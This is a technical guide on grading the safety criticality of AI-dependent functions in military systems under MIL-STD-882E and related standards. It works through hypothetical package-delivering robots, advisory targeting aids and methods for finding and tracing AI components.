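The first of these tables resembles a risk matrix, but it shows how much evidence the program needs for each function, not how risky the function is. A function with an index of 1 needs the most evidence but may be very safe.

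A program may also leave some of the work undone. The program manager must then document a choice between paying for the missing tasks and preparing a formal acceptance of the risk in the last column. An index of 1 therefore makes an omission visible to the officials who accept risks, but doesn't prohibit anything.

For catastrophic hazards, categories 1 and 2 have the same index. Adding one safety mechanism to an autonomous weapon may well make it safer, but the program must still do the same analysis, because the required work decreases only at category 3.

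### Grading the robots

The recognition network's signal triggers the handover. Nagy and Sivapragasam describe no operator who could stop the handover, and the robots share no data, so neither can correct the other. The recognition function therefore belongs in category 1. Because a wrong delivery is also catastrophic, the function's index is 1.

The category applies to a function in the context of the whole system's behaviour. In this system, the recognition network's signal determines who gets the package, even though another component moves the arms.

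The other four functions on the critical list also have an index of 1. The switching function, the timing component and the network that holds the package all act during the walk, when nobody can intervene, so they are in category 1. The mission planner works before the walk, so it could be in category 2 if someone on the staff has time to check its route against an independent record, but its index would still be 1.

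Suppose the designers now require a remote operator to confirm the recipient before the robot lets go. This single check probably brings the recognition function only to category 2, because category 3 requires redundant, independent mechanisms against each hazardous condition. If the package also has a lock that opens only with a code the recipient carries, a wrong delivery happens only if the network, the operator and the lock all fail. That design could reasonably be placed in category 3, which gives an index of 2. The category does not measure how often the operator would notice a mistake.

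According to Nagy and Sivapragasam, category 3 is the safest category for software that could cause a catastrophe and either controls hardware or provides safety-critical information. On their reading, redesigning the checks cannot make the recognition function less critical than an index of 2 while the package remains deadly.

### Why an index of 1 is a problem for a network

The only task that an index of 1 adds to an index of 2 is analysis of the code. Nagy and Sivapragasam give the example of modified condition/decision coverage, in which testers show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome on its own. Suppose the robot's ordinary code releases the package if the recognition score is above 0.9 and the person is less than two metres away. Three tests are enough:

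- With a score of 0.95 and a distance of one metre, the robot releases the package.
- With a score of 0.5 and a distance of one metre, it does not.
- With a score of 0.95 and a distance of three metres, it does not.

Each of the other tests changes only one condition from the first, and the outcome changes too, so the tester knows that both conditions work. The network that computes the score has no comparable conditions to test.

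Testing every possible input would avoid the problem. Nagy and Sivapragasam say this is possible in theory for some designs, but the calculation time makes even small systems almost impossible to analyse. A greyscale image of 32 by 32 pixels with 256 shades has about 10^2466 possible versions, and a robot's camera produces far larger images in colour.

Nagy and Sivapragasam conclude that a program probably could not complete the required work on a learned function with an index of 1. The program could instead accept a High risk, make the possible mishap less severe, or give the software less control. Until new methods of analysis exist, they consider reducing the severity or the control most effective. For the robots, a less dangerous package would reduce the severity, but the system's purpose is to deliver dangerous packages, which leaves reducing the control. That can also be hard, because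 in many applications only the AI examines the data, and checking its answer requires other information to compare it with.

Moving to an index of 2 removes a task that nobody can do, but the program still has to analyse the requirements, architecture and design of the same network. Nobody has clearly defined those analyses. Nagy and Sivapragasam's open questions for the Navy's ordnance safety office include what such an analysis means when a network's own developer has only a limited understanding of how it works.

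The better argument for the redesign is that a wrong recognition now has to get past an operator and a lock before anybody dies. The lock is itself safety-critical, but engineers can build it with ordinary code, so reviewers can apply the code analysis that makes no sense for the network.

### Justifying autonomy

The third of Nagy and Sivapragasam's six recommendations requires a program to justify any learned function it plans to leave autonomous. The program must first document how, in the design, a human in the loop, or conventional hardware or software, could provide "checks and balances", or why neither can.

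If no check is possible, the program must document the function's limits by answering these questions:

- What are the weaknesses of the technique, including its expected success rate? If developers built the function on approximated data, how much bias does this add? If they used a sample, how well does the sample represent the population?
- Did the training data come from real observations, from simulation or from both, and why are those sources valid?
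- Where does the data come from, and is there enough of it?
- Will an independent outsider review the training, validation and test data?
- Will an independent outsider validate the function's success rate against other AI functions in industry?

The last two also require a reason for a "no".

The robots would do badly here. An operator and a coded lock could check the recognition function, which answers the opening question. If the program rejected both, it would have to explain why synthetic streets, rain and night lighting are a valid substitute for the places where the robots will walk.

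These questions are useful mainly because developers face them before the design is final. A developer who has to write down why no operator can confirm the recipient may find that one can. But the questions are a weak test of whether autonomy is acceptable, because Nagy and Sivapragasam set no threshold for any answer. A program could report a poor success rate, decline the outside review, give its reasons and still satisfy the recommendation. The comparison with industry is particularly doubtful, since a recognition rate that is excellent for sorting photographs may be far too low for handing out explosives.

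### Software that only advises

Much military AI informs people's decisions rather than controlling equipment directly. For example, it may mark a vehicle on a screen as a probable missile launcher and leave a person to decide whether to attack. If the vehicle is really a school bus and the person accepts the identification, children may die, so the severity is catastrophic. The index may be 1, 2 or 3, depending on the control category.

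Suppose an analyst has a day to examine the vehicle, with photographs from another aircraft and reports from people on the ground, and would have examined it even without the software's recommendation. The software affects little more than the order of the analyst's work. This is the strongest case for calling it influential, which would put it in category 4 with an index of 3, a level that doesn't require anyone to analyse its design or code.

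Without other sources, the operator sees only a warm smudge on an infrared picture and a box around it labelled "launcher". The operator can approve the label or distrust the software in general, but has nothing to check this particular answer against. The approval adds no information, so it should not count as an independent mechanism. Having too little time has much the same effect. If a ship's display identifies an approaching aircraft as hostile and the crew has twenty seconds to respond, other sources exist but nobody can consult them. In both situations the software belongs in category 2 at best, and its index is 1.

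The standard's wording makes it harder than it should be to justify placing a targeting aid outside category 4, which covers information that "does not require operator action to avoid a mishap". That test makes sense for a warning, because ignoring a warning is dangerous. An operator can safely ignore a target recommendation, but acting on it may kill the wrong people. Read literally, the test would put every targeting aid in category 4, even one whose operator has no other source of information and no time to check.

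A reviewer can answer that category 4 covers "safety-related" information, a term the standard reserves for marginal and negligible mishaps. By that definition, a recommendation that could kill is safety-critical information, and category 3 is the lowest level of control that can be assigned to it, as Nagy and Sivapragasam also hold. But then it is unclear why the matrix has a cell for category 4 with catastrophic severity, and a program that wants an index of 3 can cite that cell.

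The description of category 2 also seems to contain a slip. In it, the time available "does not exceed" the time an operator needs to respond, which would leave the operator with barely enough time or too little. The reverse was presumably intended.

The analyst can assume that the recommendation is wrong and work out how the operator would discover this before acting. If several independent sources would reveal the error in time, category 3 is reasonable. If only one would, the software is in category 2. If none would, the operator provides no real check, and the analyst should treat the software as autonomous. For a recommendation that could cause deaths, the last two cases both lead to an index of 1, so there is little point in arguing over which applies.

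#### The words "directly result"

A program can also try to keep advisory software off the list of safety-critical functions. The definition requires that the function's failure "will directly result" in a catastrophic or critical mishap. With a targeting aid, a person decides whether to fire, so the program can argue that the death results directly from that decision and only indirectly from the recommendation. It can also point to the word "will", since the operator might have refused. On this reading, no advisory function is safety-critical, even if its operator has approved every recommendation for a year.

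A narrow reading has some merit. Commanders also use maps and weather forecasts, and an error in either could contribute to a death. If everything that informs a decision is critical, engineers can no longer use the list to decide where to look first.

But the control categories already deal with that problem. A forecast that a crew checks against other sources can stay in the analysis and receive a lower index. The narrow reading also fits poorly with the rest of the standard. Its general definition of "safety-critical" covers anything whose mishap could be catastrophic or critical and does not contain the word "directly". Software meets the test for a safety-critical item if it could contribute to the hazard, and Categories 2 and 3 expressly include software that only provides information. A targeting aid therefore still needs a control category and an index even if its function is not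 on the critical list, and an analyst who grades only the listed functions will miss it.

### Two other ways of grading

Civil aviation uses design assurance levels, which run from A to E. *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems* (Capdevila Llompart, 2023), a master's thesis on military and civil practice, takes them from DO-178, the civil standard for aircraft software. A growing number of military aircraft must also comply with DO-178, including the Joint Strike Fighter and the A400M transport.

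| Level | Worst failure condition to which the software could contribute |
|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic |
| B | Hazardous |
| C | Major |
| D | Minor |
| E | No effect on the aircraft's operational capability or on workload |

These levels depend on the consequences of a failure, with no separate grade for control. Software gets level A if its misbehaviour would "cause or contribute to" a failure that is catastrophic for the aircraft. The word "contribute" covers indirect causes, which the word "directly" excludes from the American definition. However, the harm considered is to the aircraft and its operation, which can leave out the people the aircraft's crew may shoot at.

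The 2025 paper *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products*, by the Airbus engineers de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart, works through two hypothetical military cases. In the first, a network that finds the receiving aircraft in a tanker's camera images during in-flight refuelling gets level D. In the second, a network on a surveillance drone gets level E. It recognises trucks, ships, airfields and missile launchers in infrared images and reports them to a human operator, who makes the decisions. Once the certification authority confirms level E, nothing further in DO-178 applies to the software.

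Level E is defensible for a drone that only watches, since a wrong label won't make it crash. But if the operator uses the label to choose a target, the same network has an index between 1 and 3 under MIL-STD-882E, and the index is 1 if the operator has no other source. De Cacqueray and colleagues recommend careful control of the data and training in any case, because the mission depends on the network, but a program under pressure could easily drop work that is only recommended.

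Britain scales its scrutiny differently. The Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment* (notice RN 2025/04, 2025) covers AI that influences an aircraft's flight path, propulsion or safety features. Applicants with certified aircraft should agree their approach to the AI with the Authority case by case. For uncrewed aircraft outside the certification system, scrutiny depends on the risk to the lives of second and third parties, the aircraft's technical characteristics and its planned use. Broadly, second parties are people whose work exposes them to the aircraft, and third parties are the general public.

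A scale like this can make distinctions that the criticality index cannot. A robot that passes five strangers and one that passes five thousand both have an index of 1, because a single death is catastrophic. The second robot has many more opportunities to pick the wrong person, and a grade based on risk to life can take this into account. But somebody has to estimate the risk, which MIL-STD-882E avoids for software. According to the notice, the risks from AI may be difficult to quantify, and the safety case should include that uncertainty.

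The Military Aviation Authority largely agrees with the Navy researchers on what to do about AI. It recommends designs that make the AI less critical, for example by adding safety monitors built with traditional techniques. It also does not accept testing as a substitute for careful development. Where AI replaces existing software or a human decision, the program may be able to aim for performance at least as good as before. This is a better benchmark than other AI in industry, because the earlier software or person did the same job. Like the aviation levels, though, the notice does not seem to cover a network that recommends targets unless it also affects how the aircraft flies.

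### Arguing the grade down

Each step down the scale saves a program work, and the program office that will pay for that work also makes the first judgement about the grade. Nagy and Sivapragasam's table of stakeholders includes a program manager who is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the safety risk.

The scheme can also give a program an incentive to assign the wrong grade. Suppose a targeting aid has an index of 1 and nobody can analyse its code. The program has to record a High risk, and a senior official must accept it. If the program moves the aid to category 4 without changing the software or its tests, the index becomes 3. Analysis of design and code is then no longer required, so no required work is incomplete and there is no High risk to accept.

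Neither the Navy research nor the British notice documents a program that has done this. The objection is based on the incentive and on how loosely the standard defines the categories. Mutuel reported in 2024 that her office had begun adapting the Army's criteria for control authority and level of rigor to AI, which suggests that the existing criteria leave room for argument.

- The category has changed but the design has not. A move from 1 to 3 should correspond to new mechanisms that somebody can point to on a drawing.
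- The analysis relies on "a human in the loop" without stating how many seconds the operator has, how many they need, and what they can consult besides the software's own output.
- One safeguard counts twice. A coded lock on the robot's package increases control over the hazard, but the explosives remain just as deadly. If the analyst also uses the lock to lower the severity from catastrophic to critical, the index goes from 1 to 3 instead of from 1 to 2.
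- The developer has divided a function into pieces that look harmless separately, such as "compute a score" and "act on the score".
- The program uses its own version of the matrix. The standard allows this, but only with formal approval.

Local rules can make it harder to argue for a lower grade. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026) sets such rules for an Air Force test centre. The centre rates as High a software risk that would be Serious under MIL-STD-882E, so its commander must approve it. Under the same rules, analysts should avoid assumptions where they can, and any they make must be conservative and justified.

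The centre also limits the credit for human checks. It cites error rates between 0.001 and 0.1 for people in safety-critical work, and does not let an analyst who relies on a person as a main safeguard claim a mishap probability below level C. In MIL-STD-882E, level C means "occasional", and a catastrophic hazard at that level is a High risk. This limit applies to the risk assessment, not the control category, so it would not by itself stop a program from classifying a targeting aid as influential. The rule on assumptions would help more there, because if nobody can show that the operator has a second source and the time to consult it, the conservative assumption is that the operator has neither.

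## Deciding whether a critical function depends on AI

By this point the analyst has a list of critical functions, each with a criticality index. Nagy and Sivapragasam wait until after the hazard analysis to ask which functions use AI, because the answer does not change a function's severity, control category or index. An analyst who started from the AI components would also spend time on learned models that cannot hurt anyone, and could overlook dangerous conventional software, such as the code that hands the robot's navigation over to the recognition network.

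If a critical function depends on AI, the program names the algorithm, explains why the function needs AI and justifies the function's autonomy. If the algorithm is a deep neural network, which Nagy and Sivapragasam take to mean one with three or more layers, the program also records whether it has enough training data and whether it considered older methods such as logistic regression. A more detailed analysis of the subsystem follows, with questions about corrupted inputs and the training data. A function that does not depend on AI needs only the ordinary software tasks for its index.

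Nagy (2022), in *Tips for CDRLs/Requirements when Acquiring/Developing AI-Enabled Systems*, turned these steps into an "AI Justification Report" that a contract can list among the documents a contractor must deliver. This is useful because a contractor has no duty to do the work unless the contract requires it. Nagy's slides for the same talk (2022) list 14 tasks across five stages of development. The first three are identifying the AI, justifying it and justifying its autonomy, and they are included even at the lowest of his five levels of confidence. He places all three only in the requirements stage, although AI can also enter a function later, when somebody writes the code.

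### The AI Type test

People disagree about what counts as AI, so Nagy and Sivapragasam use a score instead. A function gets one point if its developers build the algorithm from approximated data, such as simulations or synthetic images, rather than from an equation that accurately describes the physics. It also gets one point if they build the algorithm from a sample of a larger population. A function that scores either 1 or 2 is an "AI Type" and needs the same special analysis, so the score does not measure danger.

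To decide whether data is approximated, the analyst can ask whether another developer could have produced different statistics under the same conditions. Two teams that calculate the distance between the same two points should get the same number, but two teams that simulate rain will probably produce different rain. To decide whether the training set is only a sample, the analyst compares it with everything the function could encounter. A robot that accepts 40 package codes can store all 40, but no collection of photographs contains every possible view of a recipient.

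Applying the test to the descriptions of the robots gives these scores.

| Function | Approximated data | Sample of a larger population | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise the recipient | 1: most of the training images are synthetic | 1: the images show only some of the possible views and streets | 2 |
| Plan the route to the recipient | 1: the planner's statistics come from simulations | 1: the developers trained parts of it on 15,000 cases | 2 |
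| Bring both robots to the recipient together | 1 if the component learned in a simulator, otherwise 0 | 1: it can practise only some of the possible walks | 1 or 2 |
| Switch navigation to the network at the right distance | 0: the code compares a calculated distance with a fixed number | 0: the rule applies to every distance | 0 |

The analyst can decide that the timing component needs the special analysis without finding out how it learned, because it scores at least 1 either way.

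The switching function's index is still 1, so a score of 0 does not mean that the function is safe. But reviewers can carry out the code analysis that this index requires.

The score also depends on where the fixed number came from. If an engineer used the camera's optics to calculate the switching distance, the function scores 0. If the team simulated thousands of approaches and kept the distance with the best recognition rate, the number comes from approximated data, so the function scores at least 1, even though the code is the same.

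### Could conventional code do the job?

Once a function scores a point, the program has to explain why it needs AI. Nagy and Sivapragasam see both criteria as reasons to avoid machine learning in critical functions, and Nagy writes that a program should use traditional code wherever it meets the need.

For approximated data, program staff ask whether developers could build a traditional algorithm from the same approximations. Nagy adds two questions: how closely the approximations fit real-world physics, and whether developers could break them down further. For example, a planner could replace one average walking speed with separate speeds for pavement, grass and stairs.

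If the data cover only a sample of the population, program staff ask whether developers could divide the population into groups and write ordinary rules for each. Nagy's example is a regression line, which estimates unknown values from known points. If the graph already contains every point that will ever occur, the software can look up the answer without the line.

The timing component may fail this examination. Suppose the mission planner gives both robots the same arrival time, 200 seconds from now. One robot has 300 metres left to walk and the other has 240. Each robot divides its remaining distance by the remaining time, which gives speeds of 1.5 and 1.2 metres per second, and repeats the calculation every second. The robots don't have to share data, and a reviewer can check the rule in minutes. The developers would then have to explain what reinforcement learning adds, which might be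 a better choice of direction in a crowd.

The planner is a harder case. One of its components uses 17 attributes of a mission to choose among five classes of stored model. If every attribute had only two values, there would be 2^17, or 131,072, combinations. A computer could easily store an answer for each, whereas 15,000 training cases would cover at most 11 percent. But somebody would have to work out those answers, and if they came from simulations, the table would itself score a point. With ten values per attribute, there would be 10^17 combinations, too many to list.

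Nobody can write rules for every picture of the recipient, but Nagy's version of the question also covers firmware and hardware, so the program should ask whether the recipient could carry a radio tag. A tag would work for a willing recipient. If the robots stand in for guided weapons, though, the person they are looking for won't carry one, and the program has a good reason to keep the network.

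Answering these questions shows whether conventional code is possible, but not whether it would hurt fewer people. The simple timing rule might handle a blocked pavement badly and deliver the second package late more often than the learned component does. The program should therefore test both under the same conditions. The simple rule may be the better choice even if it does somewhat worse, because designers can more easily guard against a flaw they understand.

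### What the definition includes and what it misses

The AI Type definition is much wider than everyday usage. Nagy's examples of approximated data include an average speed, the word "high" used for every altitude above a threshold, and the payoff tables of game theory, which give each outcome an approximate value. He also counts decision trees built from experts' answers, because the experts normally supply only some of the possible combinations of inputs and outputs.

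This breadth leaves specialists less time for the neural networks, because they also have to examine a great deal of established military software that would score at least 1. Software that uses an artillery firing table would qualify, for example, because engineers fit such tables to a limited number of test shots. Much of the special analysis also adds little for this software, because a reviewer can follow every branch of an expert decision tree and a tester can run each one.

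The definition is wide because wrong data can cause deaths even when the code is correct. Suppose the planner assumes an average speed of 1.5 metres per second over 600 metres and expects the second robot after 400 seconds. In heavy rain the robot averages only 1.2 metres per second and arrives after 500 seconds, when the recipient has already left. A reviewer who read only the code would find no error, because the planner divides distance by speed correctly. A wide definition also makes it harder for a developer to avoid the special analysis by calling a learned model "statistics".

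A program could reduce the work by separating the two problems. It would ask the questions about data for every function with a point, and find a substitute for code analysis only for functions whose behaviour reviewers cannot read. Nagy and Sivapragasam do not make this distinction.

The test is also less objective than a points system suggests. Its definition covers the data that developers use to build an algorithm, but some of Nagy's examples, such as "high", are also inputs to the finished function. If those inputs count, the switching function would get a point because GPS gives only an approximate position, and hardly any function with a sensor would score 0. Analysts should apply the test only to the data used to build the function and consider errors in live data when they analyze the function's inputs.

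#### AI that helped to make the function

The definition can miss AI that was used in development but is absent from the finished product. Suppose a programmer asks a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text and code, to write the switching function. The resulting function compares two distances and scores 0. Giving it a point because the language model learned from a sample of the world's code would mean giving human programmers' work a point too, since they also learn from a sample of code. The test would then no longer distinguish functions that depend on AI from those that don't.

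The score of 0 is partly right, because reviewers can analyse the code whoever wrote it. The risk lies in testing and review. If the same language model also wrote the tests, they may contain the same misinterpretation of the requirement as the code, and the faulty function will pass them. Reviewers may also receive more code than they can read carefully, and the programmer who submitted it may be unable to explain a choice the model made.

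Constants set by AI pose a different problem. Suppose the robot's code releases the package when the recognition score is above 0.9, and an AI tool that tries out settings in simulation lowers this threshold to 0.7. Code analysis can confirm that the comparison works, but not that 0.7 is high enough to protect a bystander. The AI Type definition does apply here, because the number comes from simulated data. The analyst will miss this only if they don't ask where the number came from, which is an easy mistake when grading happens at the requirements stage and tuning a year later.

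### The Air Force's "complex functions"

The US Air Force's *Using AI/Complex Functions to Support Safety Critical Functionality* (2022), airworthiness advisory AA-22-02, has a narrower definition. It defines complex functions as software designs that "forgo the use of pre-programmed behaviors and outcomes" and use training with adaptive and learning algorithms to reach a solution. It lists neural networks, machine learning, artificial intelligence and "similar non-deterministic algorithms" as common classes.

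The recognition network and the timing component clearly qualify. An average speed, a payoff table and an expert decision tree do not, because a programmer has fixed what the software does with them. Conventional code that a language model wrote does not qualify either. People could argue over the word "non-deterministic", because a network with fixed weights normally gives the same output for the same picture. But a developer could hardly use the word to exclude neural networks, which the advisory expressly names.

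The consequences also differ from those in the Navy research. According to the US Air Force, complex functions typically do not meet all the verification expectations for computer systems and software in its airworthiness handbook, MIL-HDBK-516C. A program office may therefore need a special architecture and tailored standards and methods of compliance. The Air Force recommends consulting its engineering specialists early in development, but it gives no list of tasks and no questions about whether conventional code would do. The advisory dates from October 2022, so a program should ask the Air Force's airworthiness office whether it is still in force.

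### The ISO usage levels

*Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024), a technical report from two international standards bodies, covers both AI that runs inside a safety-related function and AI that engineers use to design one. The report is guidance and imposes no requirements. Its final draft (ISO/IEC, 2023) sets out six usage levels as an example of how to classify AI.

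| Level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | It runs in a safety-relevant system and can make the system's decisions automatically |
| A2 | It runs in such a system but cannot make those decisions, as when it only diagnoses faults |
| B1 | Engineers use it only during development, and the resulting function can decide automatically |
| B2 | Engineers use it only during development, and the resulting function cannot decide automatically |
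| C | It is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly |
| D | It is not part of a safety function and cannot affect one, because designers have separated the two |

Levels B1 and B2 cover cases that the Navy test misses. A switching function written by a language model would be at B1, because it hands over navigation without human approval. A second scale, the technology class, shows whether existing safety standards are enough to develop and review the AI.

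A military program should not confuse the ISO report's "safety function" with MIL-STD-882E's "safety-critical function". In the ISO report, a safety function brings equipment into a safe state, or keeps it there, in the face of a particular hazard. The coded lock on the robot's package would be one. Under MIL-STD-882E, a function is safety-critical if its failure is dangerous enough, whether or not it protects anyone. If the lock is the safety function, the recognition network could be at level C, since the lock has to prevent the death each time the network chooses wrongly. A program that took "not part of a safety function" to mean "not safety-critical" would drop the network from its list.

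The lower levels can be hard to tell apart, as an engineering example shows. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin, 2026) presents a system that forecasts how leaking hydrogen will spread while a ship takes on fuel. Operators can use the forecast to act early, and a separate conventional system shuts the operation down if the gas reaches a flammable concentration. Flehmig and colleagues put the AI at level D because the shutdown system works without it. But the forecast is meant to make shutdowns less frequent, and ISO/IEC's example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act. Level C therefore seems the better fit, although the choice of level doesn't change how independent the shutdown system is.

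The levels also don't settle what counts as AI. ISO/IEC defines an AI model as a "physical, mathematical or otherwise logical representation" of things such as a system, process or data. An average speed or Newton's laws could meet that definition, so the analyst still needs another test to decide what to classify.

ISO/IEC plans a successor, the specification TS 22440. Part 3, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, contains examples, and the comment period on its committee draft closed on 11 April 2026. In October 2026, Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as under development and knew of no standard on putting AI into safety-critical systems.

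The next table applies the three definitions to the same cases.

| Case | AI Type score | Complex function? | ISO usage level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition network | 2 | Yes | A1, or C behind an independent lock |
| Payoff table in a planner | At least 1 | No | Unclear |
| Switching code written by a language model | 0 | No | B1 |
| Release threshold tuned by AI in simulation | At least 1, if the analyst knows its origin | No | B1 |

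No single column is enough to decide whether a function depends on AI. A program can apply the AI Type test to the finished function and then ask separately whether AI helped to write, tune or test it. The program should record both answers and ask again when the code is complete.

### Looking for AI that nobody has declared

All these definitions assume that the analyst knows what is in the system. A supplier may not mention a learned model because nobody asked, or because the supplier bought the part from another company and doesn't know it contains one. The Institution of Engineering and Technology's *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), which Britain's defence science laboratory funded, recommends configuration control over third-party libraries, open-source code and AI tools as well as a project's own software and data. Configuration control means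 recording which version of each item is in use, so that engineers can trace it to the functions it serves. A search for undeclared AI can start from that record.

| Where to look | What the analyst might find on the robots | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier components | A person detector inside the "conventional" obstacle-avoidance software | A written statement from the supplier, and from its own suppliers, on whether any part contains a trained model |
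| Sensor firmware | A learned filter that sharpens night pictures before the recognition network receives them | A description of each processing step between the lens and the output |
| Planning tools | A learned weather or traffic forecast that affects the route | The origin of every data feed and stored table |
| Coding and testing tools | A language model that wrote code or tests, or a tool that tuned a threshold | A list of the tools used, and the source of each safety-critical constant |
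| General-purpose language models used by staff | A summary of the requirements that leaves one out | A note on each safety document of where AI helped and who checked the result |

Sensor firmware needs particularly close scrutiny because it can alter the data before other software receives it. A filter trained on images of faces may fill in details the camera did not capture, so the recognition network processes a partly invented face. The robot's own software inventory may not list the filter. Large files of numbers, machine-learning libraries, chips designed to run neural networks and outputs with a "confidence" value are all signs that a function may depend on AI, though none of them proves it.

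Staff use of language models is the hardest to find because it may leave no trace in the product. *Demystifying GenAI.mil & WDP for Standards Research* (Olness, 2026), an August briefing, showed Pentagon technical staff how to use the department's own AI platform on military standards. They can upload a standard, extract its requirements, compare two versions, or build an assistant that checks a contractor's proposal against it. A backup slide reproduces the prompt used to start work on the briefing. Without that slide, the audience might not have known that AI had helped to make the briefing.

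Olness warns that the AI can invent text and draw false connections. He says users remain fully accountable, should check the original document for missing context, and should have colleagues review the analysis before it changes a requirement. These are sensible checks, but the slides do not tell users to record in the finished document that AI helped to write it. If a summary drops the requirement that the first robot keep its package locked until the second is in position, programmers will never write that function, and no test of the robot's software will reveal that a language model was involved. To find the omission, someone has to compare the summary with the original list of requirements.

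Some suppliers will refuse to answer, often to protect trade secrets. If their component serves a critical function, the analyst should treat it as an AI Type until the supplier shows otherwise. This may cause unnecessary work on a conventional part, but it gives the supplier a reason to answer.

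## Tracing what feeds a critical function while the system operates

A function thread is the chain of sensors, data, software, hardware and people that a function needs to work correctly. Once the analyst knows that a critical function depends on AI, they trace its thread, first through the system in use and then through the model's development. The run-time trace comes first because it shows which model file the robot loads, so the analyst does not need to investigate the training of files that only ran in a laboratory.

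### Working backwards from the harm

The analyst starts from the harmful effect, which for the robots is a bystander holding a box of explosives, and asks which part of the system caused it and what that part needed to work correctly. The arms handed over the box, the arms needed a correct command, the command depended on a recognition score, and so on back to the camera lens. Starting at the lens would take longer because the same pictures also go into a database and help the robot avoid obstacles, so the analyst would have to follow every branch to find which ones could hurt somebody.

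Nagy and Sivapragasam drew formal architecture diagrams of their system, showing the messages, database commands and programming interfaces between its parts. An analyst without such diagrams has to make them first, and should check them against the running robot, because engineers sometimes add connections without updating the diagrams.

The table traces the recognition function. The published design does not specify thresholds, clocks or file versions, so those rows assume a typical robot.

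| Element | What it needs in order to be right | An error that could put the package in the wrong hands |
|---|---|---|
| Arms and fastening (the actuator) | A release command at the right moment, and a fastening that opens only on that command | A worn fastening opens in the street |
| Decision logic | The score, the distance to the person, and a correct rule for combining them | The code treats a missing score as a high one |
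| Threshold | The value that the test team approved | Someone leaves in a test setting of 0.5 instead of 0.9 |
| Model output | A correct score, and the angle and distance to the person | The network gives a lookalike 0.95 |
| Model file | The released version, copied without errors | The robot carries the file for a different recipient |
| Preprocessing | The same cropping, scaling and colour order as in training | The code swaps red and blue |
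| Sensor | A clean lens, enough light and a working infrared detector | Rain on the lens blurs the recipient's profile |
| Calibration | The true direction in which the camera points | An error of two degrees shifts a person 30 metres away by about one metre |
| Clock | The same time in every component | The robot treats an old picture as a new one |
| Network message | Every frame, in order, from the right camera | One frame repeats after the recipient has left |
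| Processor | Enough time and memory for each frame | An overheated chip falls behind |

Most of these errors set off no alarm. Conventional software often stops when it receives the wrong kind of input, but a network computes a score from any grid of numbers of the right size, including a picture with its colours swapped. The analyst therefore can't rely on error logs and has to work out how anyone would notice that each element was wrong.

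The trace stops at things the program does not control, such as the GPS satellites. The analyst records these as assumptions and notes what the robot does if one is false.

### Which elements are critical

An element is critical if its error could cause the hazard, either alone or together with one other likely error. This working rule is narrower than MIL-STD-882E's test for safety-critical items, which could be read to include almost every part of the robot.

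A fastening that opens by itself can kill without any other error, so it is critical. A threshold of 0.5 causes harm only if a bystander scores between 0.5 and 0.9, but that is likely on a crowded pavement, so the threshold is critical too. The database of saved pictures is critical only if the network reads from it. If the network gets its pictures directly from the camera, a damaged copy in the database cannot affect today's delivery.

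Civil aviation has a similar rule. *AC 25.1309-1A*, US Federal Aviation Administration guidance that a new edition replaced in August 2024, sets out a fail-safe design concept. Under this concept, designers assume that any single element can fail, however unlikely that is, and consider further failures unless the combination is extremely improbable. This suits hardware, whose failure rates manufacturers can often estimate.

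For software, fault-tree analysts traditionally set the probability of an error to one unless there is evidence for a lower figure. Suppose a coded lock guards the package and opens without the right code once in 1,000 attempts. If the network picks the wrong person in 2 percent of deliveries, and the two errors are independent, both occur in one delivery in 50,000 (0.02 × 0.001). But if the 2 percent was measured on a test range and the robot will walk through a city, the analyst should replace 0.02 with a probability of one, which raises the estimate to one in 1,000. The lock is critical with either figure for the network, because the chance of a wrong choice is too high to ignore.

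Two errors with the same cause count as a single error. A GPS receiver often supplies both position and time, so a jammer could disturb the robot's navigation and clock together. An analyst who marked the two as separate elements, each harmless unless the other also failed, would miss their shared cause.

The rule can extend to distant components. Suppose a pickup truck's engine fails and the second robot starts its walk late. The recipient leaves, the network selects a bystander instead, and the engine failure contributes to that person's death. A better answer is to change the design so that the robot keeps its package locked after a deadline, since it would be absurd to certify the engine like a weapon. A late truck can then cause only a failed delivery, and the critical elements are the clock and the few lines of code that enforce the deadline.

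The rule also leaves out hazards that need three errors, even if all three are common. An analyst can reduce this weakness by treating anything that happens on most days, such as rain or a weak radio signal, as a normal condition rather than an error.

### Function threads in airworthiness practice

Under section 15 of MIL-HDBK-516C (December 2014), which covers computer systems and software, US military airworthiness engineers use function threads. They identify an aircraft's safety-critical functions and trace each one through the hardware and software that supports it. MIL-STD-882E also lists functional thread testing among the tests to consider for critical software. For the robots, testers would put a person in front of the camera and check what the arms do, instead of testing the camera, network and arms separately.

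The *JSSSEH Implementation Guide* (2018), from the services' joint software safety authorities (JS-SSA), sets out similar steps for software in general. Engineers allocate each safety-significant function to subsystems and software and map it to the software design. One such function can include several software functions, and each is assigned its own criticality index. Engineers then identify requirements that limit the effects of a failure.

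The US Air Force advisory on complex functions explains why AI disrupts this practice. Traditional aircraft software has a finite set of states, predefined data and control flow, and expected outcomes, so it is predictable in normal conditions and in known abnormal ones, such as a bad input or a failed part.

A network like the one in the robots has some of these properties. Every picture passes through the same layers in the same order, so engineers can draw the thread and test whether the right picture reaches the right network on time. But they have no expected outcome for a picture nobody has seen before. A program can therefore apply most of the usual thread checks to the elements around the network and needs special methods mainly for the network itself.

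The U.S. Air Force's *Multicore Processor Environments Supporting Safety Critical Functions* calls for additional verification when a chip with several cores runs a safety-critical function. Programs on different cores often share memory, so one can slow another down. If the robot's obstacle avoidance and recognition software share a chip, a street full of obstacles could give the avoidance software enough work to delay recognition when many bystanders are nearby.

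### The switch that starts the network

The robot has two navigation threads. One steers by GPS, and the other uses the recognition network to steer by the angle and distance to what the network detects in the camera images. The switching function connects the two threads.

The switch is conventional code that needs the robot's position, the recipient's expected position and the switching distance. But it is as critical as the network, because even a badly misread picture cannot make the network steer the robot towards anyone until the switch acts. NASA similarly classifies software that controls safety-critical functions as safety-critical.

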